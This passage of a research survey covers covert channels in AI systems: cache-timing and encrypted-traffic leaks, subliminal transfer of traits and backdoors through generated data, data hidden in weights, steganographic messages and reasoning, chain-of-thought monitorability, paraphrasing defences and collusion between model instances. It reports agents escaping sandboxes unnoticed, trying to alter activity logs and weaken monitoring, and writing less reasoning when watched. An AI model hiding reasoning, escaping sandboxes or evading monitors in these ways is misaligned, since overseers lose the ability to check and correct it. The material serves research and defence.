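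An attacker needs many guesses to recover a 16-bit secret but only one to check whether anyone has asked about a particular account, and Mirage normally doesn't delay the first guess. An operator can choose to delay that guess too, but in Yan and Zhang's test this raised the wait on an ordinary first request for sensitive text from about 150 to 417 milliseconds.

### Where the saved time goes

All the sharing defences aim to let users benefit from one another's cached text without learning about that text. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, November 2026) showed that this is possible only to a very limited extent.

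Serving software processes queued requests in steps, each with a fixed limit on the amount of work. If the start of a request is already in the cache, the processor skips the work for that part and reaches the requests behind it sooner. In one test, a match of 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore test a guess at cached text by timing its own requests queued behind the guess, without using the reply to the guess itself.

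Sun and Xiao measure success by "advantage", which is the probability that the attacker says "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of saying so when it is not. Random guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. They replayed a public record of real traffic on their own server, at a quarter and half of its capacity. For a text of 1,024 tokens, timing the response to the guessed text itself gave an advantage of at most 0.19, which fits Abu Bakar's finding that load hides the signal. Timing the surrounding requests gave an advantage of at least 0.98.

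If both kinds of error are equally common, an advantage of 0.98 means a 1% error rate, or about 0.92 bit per guess. The studies used different hardware and traffic, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.002 bit above, but it shows how much a capacity estimate can depend on the receiver's method.

The method works only on texts of at least 256 tokens on a busy server, and each guess requires a burst of 20 to 176 requests. The advantage fell to between 0.60 and 0.71 for 1,024-token texts on a group of four servers, and to about 0.45 for longer texts with a 70-billion-parameter model at half load. False alarms also matter when few of the texts an attacker tries are in the cache. If one in 1,000 is, the measured error rates imply only that at least 14% of positive answers are correct. Sun and Xiao did not test any commercial service.

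Their method still defeated several defences. Under CacheSolidarity, it detected the first reuse of another user's text with an advantage of 0.98. CacheSolidarity's marks also leaked information, because they change how much of a later request the server can reuse. Random delays averaging about 20 milliseconds are far too small to prevent detection. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply, depending on how much time the cache match saved.

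Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, but their argument applies to its basic design. Mirage delays a suspicious reply while the processor moves on to the next request, so requests behind it can still finish early. Mirage's proof covers the timing of suspicious replies, not of unrelated requests in the same queue.

The general limit follows from the fact that users can notice any benefit they receive. Suppose that replacing one account's copy of a text with something new changes the probability of anything another user might observe by at most ε. If *k* other accounts have sent the text, replacing all their copies changes those probabilities by at most *k*ε. Any benefit that can vary by at most R therefore changes by no more than

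R × *k* × ε

on average. For example, if waiting times range from zero to one second, three other accounts have sent the text and ε is 0.01, sharing can save the user at most 30 milliseconds on average. If ε is zero, users gain nothing from one another's text, and only the provider can benefit, for instance by using less energy.

Sun and Xiao proved that a single server can achieve zero leakage under strict conditions, but it would have to release every reply exactly when a server without sharing would have. The provider knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add extra delay to every step that might contain a match. On a server that is always busy, they estimate that these delays would cancel the time saved by one 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds, and then keep accumulating. They advise using a separate salt for each group of users who trust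 one another, and treating any wider sharing as a decision to accept a leak.

### Topics that show through encryption

Someone who has no account with the service can also learn from response times by watching the network. Encryption hides the words of a reply but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. When a service sends a reply a few tokens at a time, the packet sizes depend on the lengths of the words, and the gaps between packets depend on how fast the model generates tokens.

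In *Whisper Leak* (November 2025), Microsoft researchers trained classifiers to recognise conversations about the legality of money laundering from packet sizes and timing alone. They used 100 versions of the question and 11,716 unrelated questions. Across 28 models from major providers, the classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many of the target conversations a classifier finds with how many of the conversations it flags are on the topic.

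The researchers also estimated how the classifiers would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the target topic. For many models, an observer could set the threshold high enough to avoid false alarms and still identify 5% to 20% of the target conversations. The classifiers reveal a conversation's topic but not its text, and the observer has to choose the topic in advance and train a classifier for it.

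The researchers tried adding random padding, sending several tokens together and inserting fake packets. Each defence made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. After Microsoft told other companies about the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure began adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply, and Mistral introduced a similar measure. Microsoft judged that the change to Azure had weakened the attack enough that it was no longer a practical risk. This padding disguises the size of packets but doesn't change their timing.

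## Training experiments: information carried in weights and generated data

Information that enters a model's training can last as long as the model does, whereas a cache keeps its contents for only minutes or days. When a developer trains a new model on text that an older one wrote, the training data form a storage channel, because the older model's state affects the text, which then affects the new model's weights. The weights are also a storage channel, since anyone who influences the training changes them and anyone who queries the finished model can observe the result.

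Experiments have shown that information can be carried in both a model's weights and the data it generates. In some, a model passed on a trait without being told to send anything. In others, researchers deliberately stored data in a model's weights that was unrelated to its task. None of the experiments below shows a model choosing to signal to a later model.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues described "subliminal learning" in 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Despite the similar name, the effect differs from Simmons's subliminal channel, whose users communicate deliberately. It is closer to a side channel because the signal is an unintended by-product of generating the data.

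Most later studies copy the procedure. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

1. Researchers instruct a model to love a certain animal, such as owls. This version is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, typically to continue a list of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
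4. The researchers train a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining responses. Then they ask it about its favourite animal.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the student in the original experiment chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Teachers that Cloud and colleagues had trained to be broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. Code and written reasoning about maths problems carried traits too.

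The usual control is a student that learns from a teacher without the special instruction. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues ran this comparison on five open models in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). Training on numbers from ordinary teachers raised the average probability of the target animal by 0.03 percentage points, compared with 3.0 points for numbers from teachers instructed to love the animal. The effect is therefore real but often much smaller than in the owl experiment. It ranged from slightly below zero in the smallest model to 9.1 points in a 7-billion-parameter model.

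Number sequences have more than enough capacity to encode a preference. Ten thousand responses of ten three-digit numbers each can hold about a million bits, while naming one animal out of 1,000 takes ten. It is harder to explain how a student model can pick up a preference from numbers that mean nothing to a human reader.

### Why shared weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. It covers one small step of training when the teacher and student start with identical weights.

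Suppose training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. The student now takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs. If squared error measures the mismatch, this step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

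Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs the researchers use. It moves closer unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student copies. If Δ was a small training step towards loving owls, the student's step also strengthens that preference or leaves it unchanged.

For example, a teacher and a student model might both start with two weights, *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, where *a* is the strength of the model's preference for owls. The student is trained to copy the teacher's output, *a* + *b*. If training raises the teacher's *a* to 1.1, its output rises from 2 to 2.1. Both weights affect the output equally, so training the student to match 2.1 raises each of its weights to 1.05. This strengthens the student's preference for owls, even though its training data contains nothing about them.

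A student with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, whose visible output is *b* − *a*, also starts at 2. Training it to output 2.1 lowers *a* to 0.95, which weakens its preference for owls. The same training can strengthen or weaken a hidden trait in a model with different weights, so the theorem gives no guarantee for such a model.

The theorem also covers only the start of training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result, which does not guarantee that later steps keep moving the student towards the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested those later steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, which also changed the extra outputs. The student learned only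 to copy those three outputs on images of random noise.

Across 100 runs, the students then recognised an average of 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. Their training steps pointed only very slightly towards digit recognition. The cosine similarity averaged 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and it was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component pointing towards digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, while the students copied the extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the component caused the students to learn digit recognition in a small network, though larger models may behave differently.

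*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific mechanism for language models. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that instructing the teacher to love an animal acts much like adding such a vector, and that training creates a similar vector in the student. Removing the vector while the teacher generated the numbers used as training data eliminated nearly all transfer of the preference. For four animals, the vector had no effect on the model's stated preferences, and the preference did not transfer at all.

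The same vector also shifts the numbers a model writes, but the shift is specific to that model. OLMo's own vector made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same preference. A student from a different model family than its teacher therefore cannot reduce its errors by adopting its own version of the preference.

### Transfer between different models

Early tests mostly found no transfer between model families. Cloud and colleagues found none from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for the control, although direct training could raise a Nemotron model to 80.9%. In August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*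 concluded that transfer requires the teacher and student to begin from the same weights.

That conclusion is too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied one shared feature at a time, including the random weights that a model has before any training. They counted how many students showed a stronger animal preference than every control student:

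| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

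In every row, transfer occurred more often than chance would explain, but it was much weaker between different models. The medians leave out students that failed to beat the controls. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that had damaged the students' general language ability.

Traits transfer between models more easily when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each possible token than when it learns from finished text. Tang and colleagues found this kind of transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities can include a raised probability for the animal's name, even if the name never appears in the text. When the researchers excluded animal names from one such test between two sizes of Pythia, almost nothing transferred. Much of this signal was therefore in the probabilities of the names themselves,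 where it was not so well hidden.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that ordinary text on many subjects can also carry traits between models. Unlike a list of numbers, such text has room for faint associations with the trait.

Choosing a student from a different family is therefore a useful defence, but it can fail. A developer also cannot predict the result by testing how well a model teaches its own copies. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to transmit a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately, so a model that teaches its own copies poorly may still affect another model. The smallest Pythia model they studied passed its preference to larger ones but acquired little from them.

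### More than a favourite animal

A press summary from Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues regarded their traits as simplistic. Dubiński and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, tried more complicated ones:

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% for the original model |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% for male names |
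| Cheats in a chess game | Nearly every game | 58.3% | 10.9% for the original model |

The French rule is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The student learned both the trigger and the response from number sequences that contained no names or French. It also applied the rule to female names that had not appeared in the teacher's training. In the chess test, students of teachers without the cheating habit cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

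The setup for the French and chess results favoured transfer because students learned from the teacher's probabilities. When students learned from finished text alone, transferring the French rule took 50 times as much data, and the rate peaked at 17% before falling to 8.5%. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible, but they do not establish how much it matters in commercial training.

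Readable text can carry a trait without any change in meaning. Gisler and colleagues had teacher models that preferred dolphins or eagles paraphrase sentences about other subjects, and used another model to discard unfaithful paraphrases. Student models trained on the rest showed a rise in preference of 19 points for dolphins and 11 for eagles. The gains were about the same, at 18 and 13 points, when the sentences insulted the teacher's preferred animal. Gains for two other animals were under three points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

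However, a student may absorb the topic of its teacher's preference more than the preference itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a student trained on numbers generated by a cat-loving teacher. When researchers used this student as the part of an image generator that interprets prompts, the generator drew cats more often. The effect was similar when the teacher hated cats.

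Some training methods can transfer misalignment even when there is no suspicious text to inspect. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), student models wrote their own responses to harmless prompts, and a misaligned teacher only scored how likely each token was. Misalignment transferred more strongly this way than when students learned from the teacher's text.

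### What weakens the effect

Subliminal learning is sensitive to details of training. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on. Transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in a much smaller model when they trained all its weights, so full training is not a dependable defence.

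The student's instructions also affect how often it shows the trait. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The original model's rate was 8.9%. A safety test could therefore miss an acquired trait if its instructions differ from those used in training.

Altering the data only sometimes removes most of the transfer. In GPT-4.1 nano, shuffling the numbers among the teacher's responses did so, which suggests that the order carried the signal. Tang and colleagues drew every number at random, matching only how often the teacher began a response with each one. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

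Yanagisawa and colleagues recommend "liminal training", which penalises the student for departing from the original model's predictions. The penalty fades during training. It cut the average gain in the target animal's probability from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points with number sequences, and from 3.3 to 0.9 with written reasoning. The students still gained 22.2 points on a maths test, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. Rewording the prompts and freezing some of the network's layers worked less consistently. But in Kitkana and Arora's digit network, liminal training reduced the students' accuracy only from 55% to 49%, because learning sped up again as the penalty faded.

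Developers can also correct the student afterwards. Askin and colleagues found that further training on good examples from almost any single subject and task restored alignment broadly, as did training from an aligned teacher. But the developer must first suspect a problem, and the data may give no hint of one. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each dataset and testing that model directly. Such tests are imperfect. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass them on to quite different degrees, depending on how the teachers had acquired them.

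### Data in spare weights

People can also deliberately store information in weights. *House of Cans* (2022) considered an insider who uses a neural network to smuggle out a company's datasets. *Co(ve)rtex* (Al Mamun, Zaree and colleagues, 2023) analysed such schemes as storage channels and estimated their capacity.

Their scenario resembles Lampson's. A customer hires a service to train a model on private data and gives the service no network connection. The service is supposed to hand over only the trained model, which corresponds to the bill in Lampson's story. A dishonest service could hide some of the data in the model and recover it by querying the model once the customer has put it online.

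Trained networks usually have more weights than they need, which leaves room to store other information. Al Mamun and colleagues removed more than half of the 61,000 weights in one digit-recognition network, and up to 95% of the 23.5 million in the larger ResNet-50, with almost no loss of accuracy. Someone who can read and write the weights directly could store at most as much data as the removable weights hold without harming the model. For ResNet-50, that is about 89 megabytes at 32 bits per weight.

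A service that can only influence training can pass much less information to a receiver who can only send queries. Neither can access individual weights, and the network uses some of its spare capacity to learn which stored value belongs to which query.

| Conditions | Amount stored in ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Direct access to the weights | Up to about 89 megabytes, in theory |
| Access only through training and queries | About 300 kilobytes |
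| The same, with training data that look ordinary | About 10 kilobytes |

The theoretical figure comes from digit recognition, and the other two come from a harder task with colour photographs, which may leave fewer spare weights. In the most restricted case, the model's accuracy on its real task fell from 94.6% to 93.7%, which a customer could easily overlook. Some of the stored values were read back incorrectly, but 10 kilobytes is enough space for more than 1,000 64-bit encryption keys.

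Al Mamun and colleagues tested two defences on the smaller network. Pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, quickly corrupted the stored data, though part of the signal remained after more than half the network was removed. If the data had been hidden using ordinary-looking training examples, pruning also made the model worse at its real task. Retraining on clean data gradually degraded the stored data and left normal accuracy unchanged or slightly higher, but it too was less effective when the training examples had looked ordinary.

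They mention another possible defence, distillation, but did not test it. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the old one. The subliminal learning results give some reason for caution if the new model starts from the same weights as the old one.

These experiments used image classifiers much smaller than current language models. How much hidden information a large language model's weights can carry depends on how many of them are spare, which cannot be determined from the ResNet-50 figures.

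### Signalling chosen by a model

In the subliminal learning experiments, researchers gave the teacher its trait, decided what it should write and trained the student. The teacher did not need to know about the student or plan to influence it. In *Co(ve)rtex*, people designed the code and operated both ends of the channel, and the network only stored what it was trained to store.

Deliberately sending a chosen message to a successor would be harder for a model. It would have to predict that its text would become training data, have some information about the model that would be trained on it, and predict how particular words or numbers would change that model's weights. The theorem shows only that imitation tends to pull a student towards whatever the teacher already is, and does not suggest that a model can make such predictions.

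Dubiński and colleagues worry about models that are secretly loyal to a person or that behave well only when cheating would not benefit them. They tested simpler stand-ins, so it is unknown whether these dispositions transfer. If they do, a model could pass them to its successors without planning to, and a monitor that searched its reasoning for such a plan would find none.

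## Experiments on text: what models can hide and what monitors miss

A monitor that reads every word a model writes can still miss information, because the model may hide it in ordinary-looking text or reason inside the network without writing the reasoning down. Researchers have tested both abilities, usually by telling a model to use one of them and measuring how well it succeeds.

### Hidden messages

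In the usual test, a sender model receives an everyday request, such as a question about travel, a short secret message, and a rule for hiding the message in its reply. A receiver, which may be a copy of the same model, gets the reply and the rule and tries to recover the message.

Later studies often compare their results with *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025). *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that Zolkowski and colleagues found leading models could pass hidden messages but were much worse at hiding a calculation. At best, they could hide the work of tracking a single two-valued quantity through a few changes.

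The 2025 study counted a transmission as a failure whenever the receiver could not reconstruct the message. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that either the sender or the receiver may have failed, so it scores the two roles separately. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none of them its developer's strongest model, each wrote 2,400 replies under six hiding rules. A program given the secret then tried to reconstruct the message from each reply.

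In 168 replies, the message was present but the receiver missed it. In 706 replies, the program found the message in a form the instructions had not specified. Gemini wrote 675 of these, or 28% of its replies, compared with 1% for Claude and 0.3% for GPT. Under one rule, the program at first found none of Gemini's messages in the expected form, but Gemini recovered 331 of 400. A monitor that knows which rule the sender received may therefore still look for the message in the wrong place.

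The researchers added some of the program's search procedures after studying the replies, so they treat these findings as exploratory. As a check, they ran the added procedures on 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages and found no matches.

Receivers differed even more than senders. Given the same 158 replies, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. Gemini had written 153 of those replies, so it may have had an advantage in reading its own style. On a separate set of 72 replies by Gemini, instructions on how to extract the hidden symbols raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. A receiver with a low score may therefore have lacked only the extraction method.

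A correct answer also doesn't prove that the receiver read every letter of the hidden message. When the researchers changed one letter of the message in 58 replies, Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in four. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. This could mean that Gemini reads most of the message and corrects an unlikely letter, as people do with a misprint.

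All these figures measure whether a message got through. They do not show whether a monitor would have noticed it.

### Hidden calculations

Schulz and colleagues included a monitor and distinguished three skills. The first is hiding a message that the model already has. The second, "encoded reasoning", is working through a problem in an unreadable format without disguising that it is doing so. The third, steganographic reasoning, combines the two. The model works through one problem in text that appears to be about another, and uses the hidden notes to reach its answer.

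The third skill matters most for monitoring. If a task is too long for a model to do without notes, and the model's notes contain nothing about that task, an overseer can reasonably conclude that the model is not doing it. This argument fails if the model can hide the notes in text about something else.

The hidden tasks were simple puzzles, such as following a ball as someone rearranges five cups. The researchers switched off the models' usual written reasoning and had them hide the steps in an ordinary answer. This tested the skill of hiding steps separately from a model's limited control over its reasoning text. GPT-5 mini acted as the monitor and rated how suspicious each answer was from 1 to 10. An answer counted as covert if it scored 3 or less.

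| How the models learned | Hidden message | Encoded reasoning | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Nearly 100% correct at every step | Improved the final answers of one model, GPT-5.5 | First few steps correct, then no better than chance |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards success | Nearly perfect within about 100 training steps | Nearly perfect almost at once | 69% correct after 760 training steps |
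| Training on correct examples | Learned readily | Learned readily | Took 2.4 to 20 times as long as hidden messages, and sometimes never learned |

The 69% is less impressive than it looks. The hidden task had five steps with two possible values each, so a model that got two steps right and guessed the other three would average 70%. The trained model got the first step right and was close to chance from the third onwards. Schulz and colleagues think that models work out the first few values internally and then write them in code. That is the same as hiding a message, because the model never reads the coded values back to continue the calculation. Their attempts to replicate the 2025 study suggest that the small benefit it reported from hidden reasoning probably had the same cause.

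The result changed when the visible task was a packing puzzle, whose answers are repetitive and contain many arbitrary choices. Only GPT-5.5 succeeded among nine leading models that received just instructions and examples. It tracked a hidden two-valued quantity through 24 steps without an error in its notes. Its final answer was right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it couldn't write notes and 50% for guessing.

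On the same puzzle, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned to hide nine steps perfectly within about 20 training steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded every correct hidden step, which would be unusual in commercial training. When they rewarded only the final answer, this model stayed at chance, but a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters reached 100% by training step 30. The larger model had begun to use the code for its calculation without being rewarded for doing so. This suggests that larger models need less help, although it does not show that a model would invent a code, because the researchers had still supplied one.

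### Reasoning that never becomes text

A model doesn't need to hide its reasoning in a code if it can reason without writing out the steps. At every layer, the network can read earlier tokens' results from the key-value cache, so later tokens can use a partial result that never appears in the text. For example, a model asked to name the capital of Spain's western neighbour may identify Portugal internally and write only "Lisbon".

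The network's depth limits this kind of reasoning. In a standard language model, a result can move to a higher layer or across to a later token, but it can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. An unwritten chain of calculation in a 60-layer network can therefore pass through at most 60 layers, however long the text is. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can start again from the bottom layer with that result as input.

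Some long tasks fit within this limit because the network can do their parts in parallel. Schulz and colleagues note that keeping a running total is one of them. But if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a model of fixed depth can follow the ball in the five-cup puzzle internally for only a limited number of moves, and has to write down the ball's position in longer sequences.

On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which accompanies a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested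 before could solve only problems estimated to take about six minutes.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers measured two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning, usually called its "chain of thought", less useful to a monitor. The abilities were solving problems without this reasoning and controlling what it contains.

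The first ability improved as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, and reducing it is a main aim of the initial training. Some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and mentions press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" transformer. Such a model runs activations through the same layers more than once, so it can do more steps of calculation before it has to write anything.

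Models' ability to control their chains of thought can increase through reinforcement learning and through training on text that other models wrote. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described poor control as reassuring. AISI later tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when asked. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

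OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. There is stronger evidence that models have these abilities than that the abilities affect monitoring. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls it an open question whether models with more control over their reasoning are harder to monitor.

### What monitors still catch

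Models' written reasoning has been very useful to monitors so far. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read it did better than those that saw only a model's actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents tried to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the monitors' catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because the monitors saw only summaries of its reasoning, or because they often caught it even without them.

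AISI tested monitors that could see only actions. It told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, restricted environments meant to limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models had stayed below 15%, and an unnamed newer model reached 32%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs.

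The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

The developers' own tests also suggest that newer models are harder to monitor. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's written reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

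Training may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible about its eventual output in its reasoning. In models deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by compressing their reasoning or training them against a monitor, the method restored much of what monitors had been able to see. In models that had not been degraded, it helped both text monitors and probes predict behaviour on three sets of tests. The method is meant to fix reasoning that lacks the information a monitor needs, without giving models more control over what they reveal.

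### Rewording as a defence

If a hidden message depends on the exact wording of a text, an overseer can try to destroy it by having another model paraphrase the text before the receiver sees it. The paraphrase should keep the text's open meaning. Unlike a monitor, the paraphraser does not have to detect the hidden message.

Anwar and colleagues tested this with summaries of loan applications. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, and decisions based on finances alone could be only about 70% accurate. The researchers trained a model to hide the nationality in its summaries and to read it back when making the decision. They used six codes. Two relied on formatting, two on word choice, and two on meaning, which covers the facts a summary includes or how it interprets them.

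They then tried a light and an aggressive paraphraser on 1,000 summaries per code. The light one kept much of the original phrasing, while they instructed the aggressive one to disrupt every channel it could without changing the meaning.

| Where the code was hidden | Accuracy before | After light paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
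| Word choice | 100% | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

The light paraphraser eliminated only one of the six codes. It reduced the other word-choice code's accuracy to 84%, which still allows about 0.37 bit per summary if errors are equally likely in both directions. A sender could compensate for the errors by repeating the message.

The aggressive paraphraser did much better against codes in formatting and word choice, but it also damaged the text. Another model compared samples of the paraphrases with the originals and judged that 16% of the aggressive paraphrases had lost or changed relevant content, compared with 3% of the light ones. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. The researchers also paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code. Accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applications that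 should be accepted but fell from 67% to 59% on those that should be rejected, partly because vague wording had replaced unfavourable figures.

Neither paraphraser had much effect on codes carried by the meaning of the text. This is a basic limit of paraphrasing, because a faithful paraphrase has to preserve what the text claims, including a misleading choice of facts. An overseer could remove such a code only by changing or withholding some of the content.

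The same limit affects a test that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic paraphrased correct reasoning from the finished model, then trained one copy of its base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrased version. If both copies perform equally well, the finished model probably did not depend on a code in its wording. But Anwar and colleagues point out that the copies would also perform equally well if the code had survived the paraphrasing. A difference in performance is also ambiguous, since the paraphraser may have removed legitimate reasoning steps.

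A paraphraser trained for the purpose worked better. It was rewarded for reducing the steganographic gap, the advantage that a receiver with the code has over a reader without it, and penalised for changing the receiver's answer. On a coin-tracking task where the model reasoned in private code words, this nearly eliminated the gap. The paraphraser had translated the code into text that the reader without the code could use, which exposed the hidden content without destroying it. Giving that reader more time to reason also reduced the gap. Both experiments used the same simple task, and training such a paraphraser requires access to a receiver that knows the code.

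### Ability and inclination

Instructing a model to hide something can prove that it has the ability, but failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Some models in these studies succeeded only after further training or a better explanation, and others refused to take part. Schulz and colleagues left Claude models out of most of their tests with instructions and examples because the prompts triggered safety refusals. Refusing an open request doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

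A model might also fail a test on purpose, so researchers would like one that does not rely on its cooperation. In December 2026, Shiromani and colleagues proposed an indirect test for steganographic reasoning in *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*. Transfer learning means that what a model learns on one task affects how it learns or performs another, so a skill may have detectable effects on tasks that do not openly call for it. The choice of tasks matters because Schulz and colleagues found that models could learn to hide messages and to reason in code without being able to combine the two, so neither skill is good evidence of steganographic reasoning.

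Prompted tests reveal even less about what models are inclined to do, because the experimenter supplies the goal and usually the code. AISI's findings about models' control over their written reasoning come from tests with explicit instructions, and 凤凰网 reports that AISI gave no figures on how often models exercise this control in ordinary use.

According to Schulz and colleagues, nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a model in commercial use. They give three possible explanations: current training offers little reward for hiding reasoning, models have too little control over their written reasoning, or the skill is hard to learn. Their experiments support the third, at least for most kinds of text, but the conditions behind the other two could change as developers alter their training. In earlier experiments they cite, hidden messages and encoded reasoning both emerged unprompted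 when researchers trained models against a monitor. A developer who penalises suspicious reasoning may therefore teach a model to disguise it.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they think someone is watching. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. This makes a test a poorer guide to what a model does when it believes nobody is checking, although writing less is not the same as hiding a message.

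OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra agents had tried to alter their own activity records and weaken monitoring of the company's internal work. This is evidence that the agents were inclined to evade oversight. However, their written reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and the evaluation group METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

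## Collusion between model instances: experiments and detectors

To collude, a model instance that can hide a message needs a partner that can read it and will act on it. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) named this problem and was the first to state it formally. The paper describes a group of agents by the channels between them, which agents may use each channel, what the agents know about one another, and what a monitor can observe.

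Instances can collude through a hidden channel only if they share an aim that their overseers have not allowed, interpret a code the same way, have a usable path between them, and go unnoticed by the monitor. Identical weights can help copies of one model share an aim and a code, but they guarantee neither and provide no path.

### What copies have in common

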